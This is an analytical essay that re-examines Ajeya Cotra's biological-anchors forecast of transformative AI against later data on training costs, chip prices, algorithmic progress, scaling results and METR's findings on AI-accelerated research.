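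Sales did not stay slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months later. In January 2026, reviewing her forecasts on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported that she had expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of about $17 billion a year by December 2025, but the figure was about $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from the survey she was answering, which seems to have given too low a starting value for 2024. Still, revenue was clearly higher than she expected, and a reader who had responded to slow sales in 2022 by expecting transformative AI later should have reversed that change.

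Cotra's 2022 revision hardly addresses the rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter asked that year whether she still assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, when newer data suggested every year. As a reader of Astral Codex Ten observed in 2026, none of her updates simply raised that rate, although it turned out to be the input with the largest error. She added feedback from investment to her account, but updating the measured rate would have improved the forecast more.

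### The threefold update

Cotra put a number on how far she had moved. A probability of 15% is odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176. A probability of 35% is odds of 0.35/0.65, or about 0.538. Dividing gives

(0.35/0.65) / (0.15/0.85) ≈ 3.05

She called this a likelihood ratio of about 3 and explained in a footnote that it covered both her observations and "logical updates from thinking more".

The second part is a problem because a likelihood ratio requires an observation, and the claim that automating AI research would be enough is an argument. Cotra could have made that argument in 2020 whether TAI was 15 years away or 60. It shows that she would have given a figure other than 15% if she had thought for longer. Dividing the new odds by the old odds gives a number whatever caused the change, even the discovery of a typing error in a spreadsheet.

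The starting figure of 15% is also rough, because the model's own output for 2036 was nearer 18%. A reader who looked up the curve found 9.13% for 2031 and 10.64% for 2032, a gain of 1.5 points in a year. Four more years at that pace would give 16.7%, and the yearly gain was still rising, so 18% is about right. Starting from 18%, the odds are 0.22 and the ratio falls to about 2.5. Rounding matters as much. If 15% stands for anything between 12.5% and 17.5%, and 35% for anything between 32.5% and 37.5%, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.2.

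The price correction alone would multiply the odds for 2036 by an estimated 1.4, out of the total factor of 2.5. Under Cotra's trends, affordable computation grows tenfold in about two and a half years, so making computation nearly ten times cheaper from the start brings every date forward by about that much. The probability in her model rose by roughly two percentage points a year between 2036 and 2050, so the correction would lift the 2036 figure from 18% to about 23%. The other changes together account for a factor of about 1.8. Most of that must come from the four arguments she ranked above her observations, so the evidence from 2020 to 2022 may have contributed very little.

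Even a ratio based only on observations would not test the biological anchors framework, because Cotra compared worlds where TAI arrives by 2036 with worlds where it does not. Someone who rejects the framework could make the same comparison and get the same ratio without becoming more confident in the anchors.

Cotra's probability of TAI also rose faster in the revision, going from 10% to 60% between about 2026 and 2050 instead of between about 2032 and 2064. A commenter pointed out that if TAI had not arrived by 2040, her numbers implied only a 20% chance of it in the following decade, which the commenter thought was too low. Cotra conceded that she might change the details on reflection, but defended the general shape. She argued that spending on training was rising quickly because it had started low. If developers were spending tens of billions of dollars by the 2040s without reaching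 TAI, they would find it hard to keep increasing the amount, so each further year would add less to the probability.

Another commenter suggested a check borrowed from machine learning, where researchers hold back some of their data and test the finished model on it. Cotra could rebuild her forecast using only what people knew in 2018 and see whether it needed changing by 2020. This would show how much the forecast date depends on the latest results, though it wouldn't test the anchors. Cotra worried that she had a motive to revise too little, because she thought large revisions would make her earlier views look unreasonable. She also noted that most of her friends believed in short timelines, that for two years nearly all her critics had said her dates were too late, and that she spent far more time imagining fast futures than slow ones.

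### The scaling result that pointed both ways

Cotra's revision counted one discovery as a reason for a later forecast, even though it let developers improve AI with less computation. In 2022 DeepMind published the results of training more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. The researchers found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. To use computation efficiently, a developer who doubles the number of parameters should also double the amount of text. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla with as much computation as their earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

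In Cotra's formula, data grows more slowly than in proportion to the number of parameters, as that number to the power 0.8. Changing the power to 1 raises her estimates. For a model with 3e14 parameters, the formula with the constant used earlier gives about 6.5e14 data points. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 per parameter. At that rate the larger model needs 6e15 data points, which means about nine times as much data and computation. Under her trends, this makes the neural network anchors about two and a half years later. Her full forecast changes less, because her wide range around 0.8 already gave substantial weight to powers of 1 and above.

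Several commenters thought she had the direction wrong. One argued that the old recipe still worked and anyone could keep using it, so a better recipe could only reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance and should bring TAI closer.

Cotra and her critics disagree because they hold different things fixed. Cotra takes the size of the model from the brain and asks how much data a model of that size needs. Her critics fix the performance and ask how little compute can achieve it. If a transformative model must be about as large as a brain, and the brain was trained about as well as a brain can be, the discovery that large models need more data raises the estimate of the compute required. If the model only has to perform well enough, the discovery lowers the estimate, because a smaller model will do. One commenter complained that the framework is "always waiting for its 'sufficiently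 expensive model'", however good the models that need less compute become.

Another commenter explained why the brain might be a poor guide to how large a network needs to be. An animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, and both are close to impossible. Natural selection may therefore have favored large brains because they learn more from scarce experience, whereas a developer with plenty of text could manage with a much smaller network. The reply was that a larger network learns more from each new example, which matters more for general intelligence than performance on familiar tasks does. Developers also have limited data. One estimate at the time was that about 3.2 trillion tokens of text were publicly available, and 6e15 is nearly 2,000 times that, though developers can also train on video, audio and the results of practice.

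The critics have the stronger argument. The framework has no independent evidence that a transformative model must be brain-sized, so it should not treat a way to reach the same performance with less compute as a delay. Commercial practice has also moved away from the assumption. In a later re-examination of the Chinchilla results, Epoch AI points out that companies usually do better to train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run. A developer following that advice has a reason never to build the brain-sized model that Cotra's calculation assumes.

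This episode complicates testing the forecast. A quantity in the formula was measured cleanly well before TAI, but people who accepted the measurement could not agree whether it should make the forecast earlier or later.

### Cotra's dates since 2022

Cotra has since shortened her timelines further. In an exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, she described timelines that a reader translated as a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model gave 5.2% by 2028 and about 10% by 2031 or 2032, and the reader called each change roughly fivefold. Measured in odds, as Cotra measured her own revision, the changes are about sixfold and eight- to tenfold. But the milestone in the exchange was much weaker than TAI, which accounts for part of the difference.

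She gave a similar date in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025. She expected AI that beats the best human experts at any task done remotely from a computer, "probably in the early 2030s". Many people around her expected such progress sooner. She recalled a panel in New York the year before where seven or eight people raised their hands to say that AI would be able to do everything humans can by 2030, and she did not. Asked what evidence might settle such disagreements, she pointed to measurements of whether AI speeds up software development and AI research. AI had slowed developers down in a randomised trial by METR, but she did not expect that to remain true.

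For 2026 she made predictions that she could check within the year. The January post gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of December, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. She also predicted that the longest task time horizon METR reported would be 24 hours. (The figure is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and it stood at about five hours.)

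By March she thought the second prediction was far too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on METR's test, only two and a half months after the previous record. Few of the test's tasks were still hard enough for the model, so the uncertainty ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once in about six attempts at each. Cotra now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She kept her 10% probability of automated AI research, which other forecasters had told her was high, and said that for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out.

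In another 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she divided the automation of AI research into stages. She expected that within a couple of years AI systems would be able to make some progress without any humans. She thought that a couple of years after that, removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people would, and that within another year people would be a hindrance.

In November, METR published an investigation of Anthropic. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR found that the company's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She said that, taken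 naively, it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

Cotra's argument addresses the 2022 objection about chips. Progress comes from more computation and from better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithmic progress sped up, it would have to triple for the overall rate to double. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour, the square of three. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, she gets a range of four to nine times the labour. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff had informally put the figure at about 12.

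On this account, the 2022 commenter was right that chips hold research back. They reduce a roughly tenfold gain in labour to a doubling of progress, though that is still enough to matter. This evidence, none of which involves a comparison with brains, also favours Cotra's revised view over her original one. In her 2020 model, algorithms improved along a fixed trend, but by 2022 she expected automation to speed up that improvement.

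The strength of this evidence is harder to judge, because METR withheld most of what its investigators found most informative, along with their reasons for crediting AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues were persuaded, and all of them now expect AI in 2027 that a company would rather have than the best human researchers, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. But under Cotra's arithmetic, METR's range of speed-ups implies a much wider range of labour. If computation and algorithms contribute equally, and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, a speed-up of 1.3 times needs about 2.6 times the labour, and a speed-up of 3 times needs 25 times.

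## What the framework forecast about spending, hardware prices and algorithms

Cotra's 2020 report forecasts the cost of the largest training run, the price of computation and algorithmic progress. These input forecasts contain the only numbers in the report that can be checked before transformative AI arrives.

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked forecasters to predict several of the quantities Cotra had forecast. The forecasters had about two more years of evidence than she did.

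### What the largest training runs cost

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion by 2025, with spending doubling every two years after that. To get the doubling time, she estimated what a company would pay for a whole AI project and the share it would spend on the final training run. She capped spending at 1% of GDP, based on comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

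The early figures look somewhat high. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020. Cotra had argued that unreleased models might cost two to eight times as much as published ones. The true maximum would then be between $9 million and $37 million, which would make $20 million reasonable. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $50 million, less than Cotra had expected a year earlier. By 2022 she was a little less confident that there would be a billion-dollar training run by 2025.

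For 2025 the best comparison is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year. Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $400 million to train. Cotra's main forecast was $1 billion, and her conservative one was $300 million. If there was a more expensive training run that nobody outside the company has priced, the outcome would be closer to her main forecast. Her forecast started too high, but this was partly offset because it also grew too slowly. Costs rose about 87-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4.5, or 2.6 times a year, while her curve rises 50-fold in five years, or 2.2 times a year.

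The tournament's forecasts were much less accurate. The median forecast for the most expensive run of 2030 was about $100 million, and forecasters near the top of the range said only $250 million. GPT-4 cost more in 2022 than they expected for 2024, and GPT-4.5 passed $250 million five years early. Kokotajlo found the forecasts baffling, since Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in computing. In their defence, the forecasters answered before ChatGPT came out and before outsiders knew much about GPT-4.

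According to Hadshar, putting the tournament's inputs into Cotra's model, with her compute thresholds unchanged, moves the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090. Spending accounts for more of that shift than any other input, and on spending, at least, the evidence clearly favours Cotra's forecast over the tournament's.

The cost of a single run has since become a poorer guide to what developers can afford. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Developers had found that they could greatly improve models through post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and they put their limited computation there. GPT-4.5's cost was equal to about 6% of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. A company that could have paid for a billion-dollar run may have had better uses for the money. Epoch AI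 expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5, which would mean the largest runs were growing again.

### The price of computation

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020 and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, which implies 4e17 FLOP per dollar by 2025. The best chips had already passed that, at about 4e18 FLOP per dollar by one of Epoch AI's estimates, and extending the trend to 2025 gives about 6e18.

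Nearly all of this error came from the 2020 starting price. In 2022 Cotra listed three corrections to that price, by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to about 9.4. With the corrected starting value, her trend gives 3.8e18 for 2025, within a factor of two of the estimate. The comparison is rough because her figure allowed for the time that chips spend idle or waiting for data, and a figure for the best chip may not.

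Cotra's forecast of how fast hardware prices would fall has held up well. One Epoch AI estimate is that the computation per dollar from the best chips grows by about 26% a year, which halves the price of computation every three years. Another estimate is 35%, which halves it every 2.3 years. The tournament's forecasters expected prices to fall more slowly, and mentioned physical limits, scarce materials and a shift of engineering effort towards memory.

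However, five years is a small part of a forecast in which prices eventually fall by a factor of a million. Cotra was relying partly on technologies not yet in large-scale commercial use, such as optical computing, and considered her price forecast fairly unreliable after 2040. The tournament's objections mostly concern those later decades, so they could still be right.

### Where the algorithmic forecast went wrong

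Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They trained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, and counted the FLOP used. The 2019 classifier needed about 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months.

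She had some supporting evidence from outside machine learning. On fixed hardware, the running time of commercial software for a family of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years. In Christiano's summary for her, a 2013 survey of six fields by Katja Grace suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then slowed the rate for two reasons. First, researchers could tune their programs directly for these narrow benchmarks, whereas gains for TAI have to carry over from other tasks because nobody can tune for it before it exists. Second, TAI might need separate advances in vision, language and movement, all of which would have to arrive before the total compute required fell. She finally estimated that this requirement would halve every two to three years, an improvement of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year.

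In 2025, Crox used an estimate from Epoch AI's work on language models of about a threefold improvement a year, which is nearly 1.6 halvings. Cotra's halving time of two and a half years is only 0.4 halvings a year. She had chosen a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's result of 0.75, but using their figure unchanged would have removed less than a third of the shortfall.

Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the savings, while the frontier had much more room for improvement. Later research found that measured rates can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. His explanation is probably right, but two analyses of image classification also produced different rates. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement per year. A forecaster who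 waited two years could therefore have come close to the later figure without looking at language models.

Some critics noticed the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the forecast depended on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had focused on the wrong things. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra forecast. He also objected that she had used fixed values instead of probability distributions for the halving times of prices and algorithms. The fixed values make the forecast harder to score, because Cotra never said how surprised she would be by a threefold yearly improvement, and nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from her numbers without that.

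### What happens to the date when the inputs change

Crox used Davidson's 2023 model, which includes feedback from investment and automation, rather than rerunning Cotra's spreadsheet. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson set the threshold for AGI by the same method as Cotra. Davidson's threshold was 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

Davidson added the assumption that going from AI that can automate 1% of tasks to AI that can automate all of them takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, with a hundredfold increase needed to reach 20% and a further ten-thousandfold increase to reach 100%. This partly fills the gap that critics saw in Cotra's report, because the model then makes predictions about weaker systems.

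Alexander writes in his retrospective that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into this model and got a forecast of AGI in 2030. But Crox made two changes, and only the first was to the input forecasts.

| Settings in Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower threshold | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is the mean across scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035, in which Crox also varied how quickly growth slows. So the corrected growth rates bring the date forward by about five years, and reaching 2030 also requires a lower threshold.

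Crox lowered the threshold from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000. He guessed that the best models of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, estimated their effective compute at about 1e27 FLOP, and used Davidson's assumption to extrapolate from there to the new threshold. The 2.5% figure is a judgement about how useful AI assistants were to researchers, which he admitted was hard to support with evidence. Others could reasonably have chosen 0.25% or 15%.

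Alexander and Crox also give different figures for yearly growth in effective compute. According to Alexander, it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, when Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6. Crox puts actual growth at about 12 and the forecast at 2.5. Their figures for actual growth differ because Alexander has physical computation growing by a factor of 3.6 a year and Crox by four to five, while both put algorithmic improvement at about 3. Alexander's forecast figure of 3.6 is about right for Cotra between 2020 and 2025, since spending growth of 2.2, a price improvement of 1.3 and an algorithmic improvement of 1.3 multiply to about 3.8. Crox's 2.5 describes Davidson's original settings. Both comparisons show effective compute growing several times faster than forecast.

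A rough calculation shows what the algorithmic correction would do on its own to Cotra's forecast. Under her 2020 trends, a developer could afford the equivalent of about 2e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms by 2050. Keep her forecasts for spending and prices, including the original starting price, but let algorithms improve threefold every year. A developer then reaches the same point late in 2034, when the largest run costs about $28 billion:

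2.8e10 dollars × 5.7e18 FLOP per dollar × 9 million ≈ 1.5e36 FLOP

The last factor is the improvement in algorithms, which comes from tripling for 14.6 years. Changing this one number moves the date by about 15 years, which supports Alexander's claim that this input caused most of the forecast's error. But this calculation assumes that researchers keep up the pace for another decade, and Cotra expected the trend to level off.

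### Why only half of the algorithmic forecast can be checked

The time it takes for better algorithms to halve the computation needed for training depends on the task, whereas the dollar cost of a training run means the same thing whatever the model can do. Cotra forecast how fast the computation needed for transformative AI would fall, and nobody can measure that until someone knows how to train transformative AI. All the measurements are of image classification or language.

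A defender of Cotra's forecast could accept that the compute needed for language models falls threefold a year and still maintain that the compute needed for TAI falls only 1.3-fold. Cotra slowed the rate down because TAI differs from the tasks on which people had measured progress. This defence was easier to make in 2020, when those tasks were things like labelling photographs. It gets weaker as the measured tasks include more of the work that TAI would do.

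Kokotajlo thought the bias ran the other way, because such measurements miss new algorithms that let programs do things older ones could not do at all, as in Christiano's chess example.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the size of the training run. David Schneider-Joseph, who commented on Crox's work, gave the example of the transformer, which outperforms older designs at the scale of today's models but does worse than they do in small models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each input. It might save roughly 10% of the computation in a run of 1e20 FLOP and three quarters of it in a run of 1e25. A researcher who tested it on a small run and one who tested it on a large run would then report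 very different rates of progress, and both would be correct.

Cotra's framework requires the measurement at the largest scale, because it depends on how much computation the algorithms of 2020 would need to match a much better system. Measuring this directly would mean training a 2020 design with thousands or millions of times more computation than a modern one uses. That is unaffordable, and the new algorithm is valuable because it makes so much computation unnecessary.

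### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent results show how widely the rate can vary. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best public training recipe and the best public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models with combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 1e19 FLOP, better text cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years.

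That is a factor of 1.9 a year, well below 3. The recipes alone improved by a factor of 1.24 a year, slightly slower than Cotra forecast. Whether she was wrong therefore depends partly on whether better data counts as algorithmic progress. It should count for her purposes, because she wanted to know how much computation a developer would need, and a developer with better data needs less.

But these runs were about 10,000 times smaller than GPT-3's. Patel and Han think the new recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by preventing the failures that occur as models and computing clusters grow. Small runs cannot show this benefit, so their recipe figure is probably too low for frontier models. They also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models more than large ones, so their data figure may be too high.

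A public contest gives a much faster rate. Since May 2024, programmers have competed to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy in the least time. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speedup in 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year. The contest rewards direct tuning for a single target, which Cotra warned about, and some of the time saved may come from using the chips better without needing fewer operations. METR cautions that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion.

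| Measurement | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 2019–2025 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Patel and Han, recipes and text | 2019–2025 | 44 | 1.9 |
| METR, speed contest | 2024–2026 | 31 | 6.5 |
| Cotra's forecast for TAI | from 2020 | – | 1.3–1.4 |

Only the recipe figure is as low as the forecast, and that figure leaves out the larger source of improvement. There is strong evidence that Cotra's rate was too low, but much weaker evidence for a figure of exactly 3.

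The newest data come from inside the frontier companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which they learn from a very large dataset. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to text it has not seen before. Pachocki hoped that developers could use such measurements to agree on shared safety limits.

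In METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of models since GPT-3.5 on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Log-perplexity falls when a developer uses better algorithms and also when it uses more computation. The graph does not separate the two, so what looks like a large acceleration in algorithmic progress may partly or wholly reflect more computation. The slow years are just as ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. OpenAI could have made large gains in efficiency over that time and used them to train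 cheaper models of the same quality. That would be rapid algorithmic progress by Cotra's definition, but the graph would show a flat line.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) also offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the 2026 jump, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computation it had been unable to use. On this account, part of the fall in log-perplexity should be attributed to the earlier years. Log-perplexity fell by an average of about 0.06 a year from early 2024 to November 2026, less than three times the old rate. Mowshowitz gives further reasons for doubt, including a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens and the small test sample, although he thinks the acceleration is probably real.

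All of this concerns only pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's equivalent curve in December and noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. The omission seems to be large. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. The result may not carry over to the leading companies' models.

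If AI has begun to speed up research, no constant halving time will forecast progress accurately. Anthropic said in a securities filing in November that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra interpreted METR's findings about the company as showing that it had already reached that threshold. If she is right, a rate measured over 2020 to 2025 would be too low for the following years, and Crox's figure would need correcting, as Cotra's did.

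### What the results say about the anchors

The results provide little evidence for or against the anchors, because a sceptic about brain comparisons could have made the same input forecasts. The spending result comes closest to an exception, since developers would hardly have paid $400 million for one run if larger runs had stopped producing better models. Suppose such a run by 2025 had a 50% chance of happening if scaling kept working and a 10% chance if it stalled. The run would then favour scaling by a likelihood ratio of 5, but it would barely help to distinguish Cotra's anchors from another account on which scaling works, where the ratio is about 1.

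The miss on algorithms makes TAI look closer, but it isn't evidence about which anchor is right. Correcting a threshold that was too high would also make the forecast date earlier. Kokotajlo said in 2023 that replacing only Cotra's threshold distribution with one he found reasonable would give a median of about 2030. A forecast of 2030 can therefore come from correcting the trends, removing most of the weight from the higher anchors, or doing some of each, as Crox did.

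Faster algorithmic progress creates a difficulty for the anchors, which are tied to the algorithms of 2020. Part of the estimate comes from Cotra's comparisons of human designs with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that *Open Thread 422* reprinted in 2026, Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so Cotra would have reached much the same estimate 20 years earlier or later.

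It is unclear from which year the algorithmic improvements should start to count. If they halve the computation required every two and a half years, moving the starting year by 20 years changes the requirement by a factor of 256, which is small compared with the range of the anchors. If algorithms improve threefold every year, the same move changes the requirement by a factor of about 3.5 billion, which is more than the difference between the short and long horizon anchors. Anyone who adopts the faster rate therefore needs a much better reason for tying the brain comparison to 2020.

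## What it means when training runs pass the lowest thresholds without producing transformative AI

Checking the input forecasts hardly tests the compute thresholds, but every large training run tests the lowest ones. If a developer uses 1e25 FLOP to train a model that falls short of TAI, a threshold below 1e25 becomes less likely. The lost probability moves to the higher thresholds in proportion to the weight they already had. Cotra made this kind of update in the 2020 report.

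### The update Cotra made in 2020

Cotra raised the lifetime anchor a thousandfold, from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP. She calls the increase somewhat arbitrary and put a wide spread around it, but she had several reasons for making it so large. AlphaStar had learned from about 10,000 human lifetimes of play, and OpenAI's Dota program from about 200. Babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and physics, which a model might need extra training to learn. Comparisons of technology with nature also suggested that human products take ten to a thousand times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much to make, and she thought training a model was more like making a product than running one.

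But a median of 1e27 FLOP was hard to reconcile with the state of AI at the time. It implied a substantial chance that TAI would take less computation than AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP, and a large chance that a training run costing between $30 million and $1 billion would be enough. Many companies could have paid for such a run, but none had produced a transformative model. Cotra argued that if the anchor were right, investors were badly mispricing AI, and economic growth could jump from 3% to 30% a year without passing through intermediate rates.

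So she set the probability of any threshold below 1e23 to zero and left the probability of thresholds above 1e27 unchanged. Between those points, the share of probability she kept rises evenly with each power of ten, from a quarter at 1e24 to half at 1e25 and three quarters at 1e26. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short horizon anchor's and less than 5% of any other anchor's.

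The lost probability all came from the low end, so the middle of the lifetime anchor rose to about 1e28 in Epoch AI's summary. The anchor as a whole also lost credibility, because it had given more probability than the other anchors to something that did not happen. Cotra describes this loss of credibility as almost a factor of two. But a loss of 30% is a factor of about 1.4, which would reduce a weight of 7% to 5%. She settled on 5%, partly because models also learn less efficiently than people do.

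AlphaStar's failure to transform the economy is alone only weak evidence that TAI needs more compute than AlphaStar used, since DeepMind was only trying to win at StarCraft. The argument assumes that companies would notice a cheap way to build TAI and pay for it, but they may not notice. In 2020, several companies could have afforded the roughly $50 million that GPT-4 cost two years later. GPT-4 was worth far more than that, yet nobody had trained anything like it. Better algorithms explain some of the delay, but probably not all of it.

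### The same update with a run from 2026

Developers now say they are trying to build very general AI, so their largest runs are a fairer test than AlphaStar was. They seldom publish how much computation they use. According to Epoch AI in September 2026, the largest run of known size was xAI's Grok 4 (2025), at about 5e26 FLOP.

Estimates of training compute for newer models rely on guesses about the chips used. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt, assumed that a developer devoted 300 megawatts of hardware to one run, or about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Together, these chips can perform 4e20 low-precision operations per second, so three months at 40% utilisation would give 1.3e27 FLOP. The commenter considered roughly 1e27 FLOP reasonable for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model codenamed Spud. *Over Eight Months of Progress in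 Two*, an analysis of Mythos, notes that the long-run trend would also put Mythos at roughly 1e27, but found no reliable estimates for recent models. The round figure of 1e27 is good enough for an example.

The run equals a thousand times the computation a brain performs during childhood, which is exactly Cotra's median before her update. Google's PaLM had passed the amount for one childhood in 2022, with 2.5e24 FLOP. But Cotra's thresholds assume 2020 algorithms, so the run is equivalent to a larger one in 2020, and how much larger depends on how fast algorithms have improved. The table also includes a 2028 run of 2e28 FLOP, which *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts.

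| Algorithmic progress | 1e27 FLOP in 2026 | 2e28 FLOP in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2.5 years | 5e27 | 2e29 |
| Requirement falls threefold every year | 7e29 | 1e32 |

In the first row, six years contain 2.4 halvings, which multiply the run's effective compute by about 5. In the second, tripling every year for six years multiplies it by 3^6, or 729. So the 2026 run is half the lifetime median of 1e28 at the rate Cotra expected, and about 70 times that median at the rate Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) takes from Epoch AI's work on language models.

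Cotra's detailed settings widen the gap. She assumed that the lifetime anchor's requirement halves only every 3.5 years, which puts the run at about 3e27. She also assumed that better algorithms could reduce that requirement by at most a factor of 100 by 2100. Six years of threefold annual progress is already well past that limit. Counting only the first factor of 100 would respect the limit, but the run would still be worth 1e29, ten times the median.

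### How far one run moves the forecast

If the 2026 run rules out the lifetime anchor completely, that anchor's 5% of the weight is spread proportionally over the others, multiplying each of their weights by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The medium horizon anchor, for example, goes from 30% to 31.6%. On Cotra's original trends, the median date moves from 2052 to about 2054, a much smaller shift than the roughly 15 years by which faster algorithmic progress would bring it forward.

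Even this overstates the effect, because part of the lifetime anchor would remain after the run. Removing 30% of the anchor's probability raised its median from 1e27 to 1e28, so its probability is spread thinly over the powers of ten. If its upper half is roughly bell-shaped, about a fifth of the anchor lies above 7e29 and would remain. At Cotra's slower rate of progress, more than half would remain. The faster rate partly offsets this by also removing some of the low end of the short horizon anchor.

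The test becomes much stronger at higher thresholds, where Cotra put more of the weight:

| Anchors ruled out | Weight removed | Other weights multiplied by | "None is enough" rises from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1.05 | 10.5% |
| Lifetime and short horizon | 25% | 1.33 | 13.3% |
| The same and genome | 35% | 1.54 | 15.4% |
| The same and medium horizon | 65% | 2.86 | 28.6% |

Ruling out the short horizon anchor as well would move the median on Cotra's original curve to the late 2060s. The anchor's median is 1e31 in Cotra's text and 1e32 in Epoch AI's summary. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the 2026 run is 14 times too small to reach the first figure and 140 times too small to reach the second, but the run expected in 2028 passes both. At Cotra's slower rate of progress, the 2028 run is still at least 50 times too small. How soon this test becomes informative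 therefore depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress.

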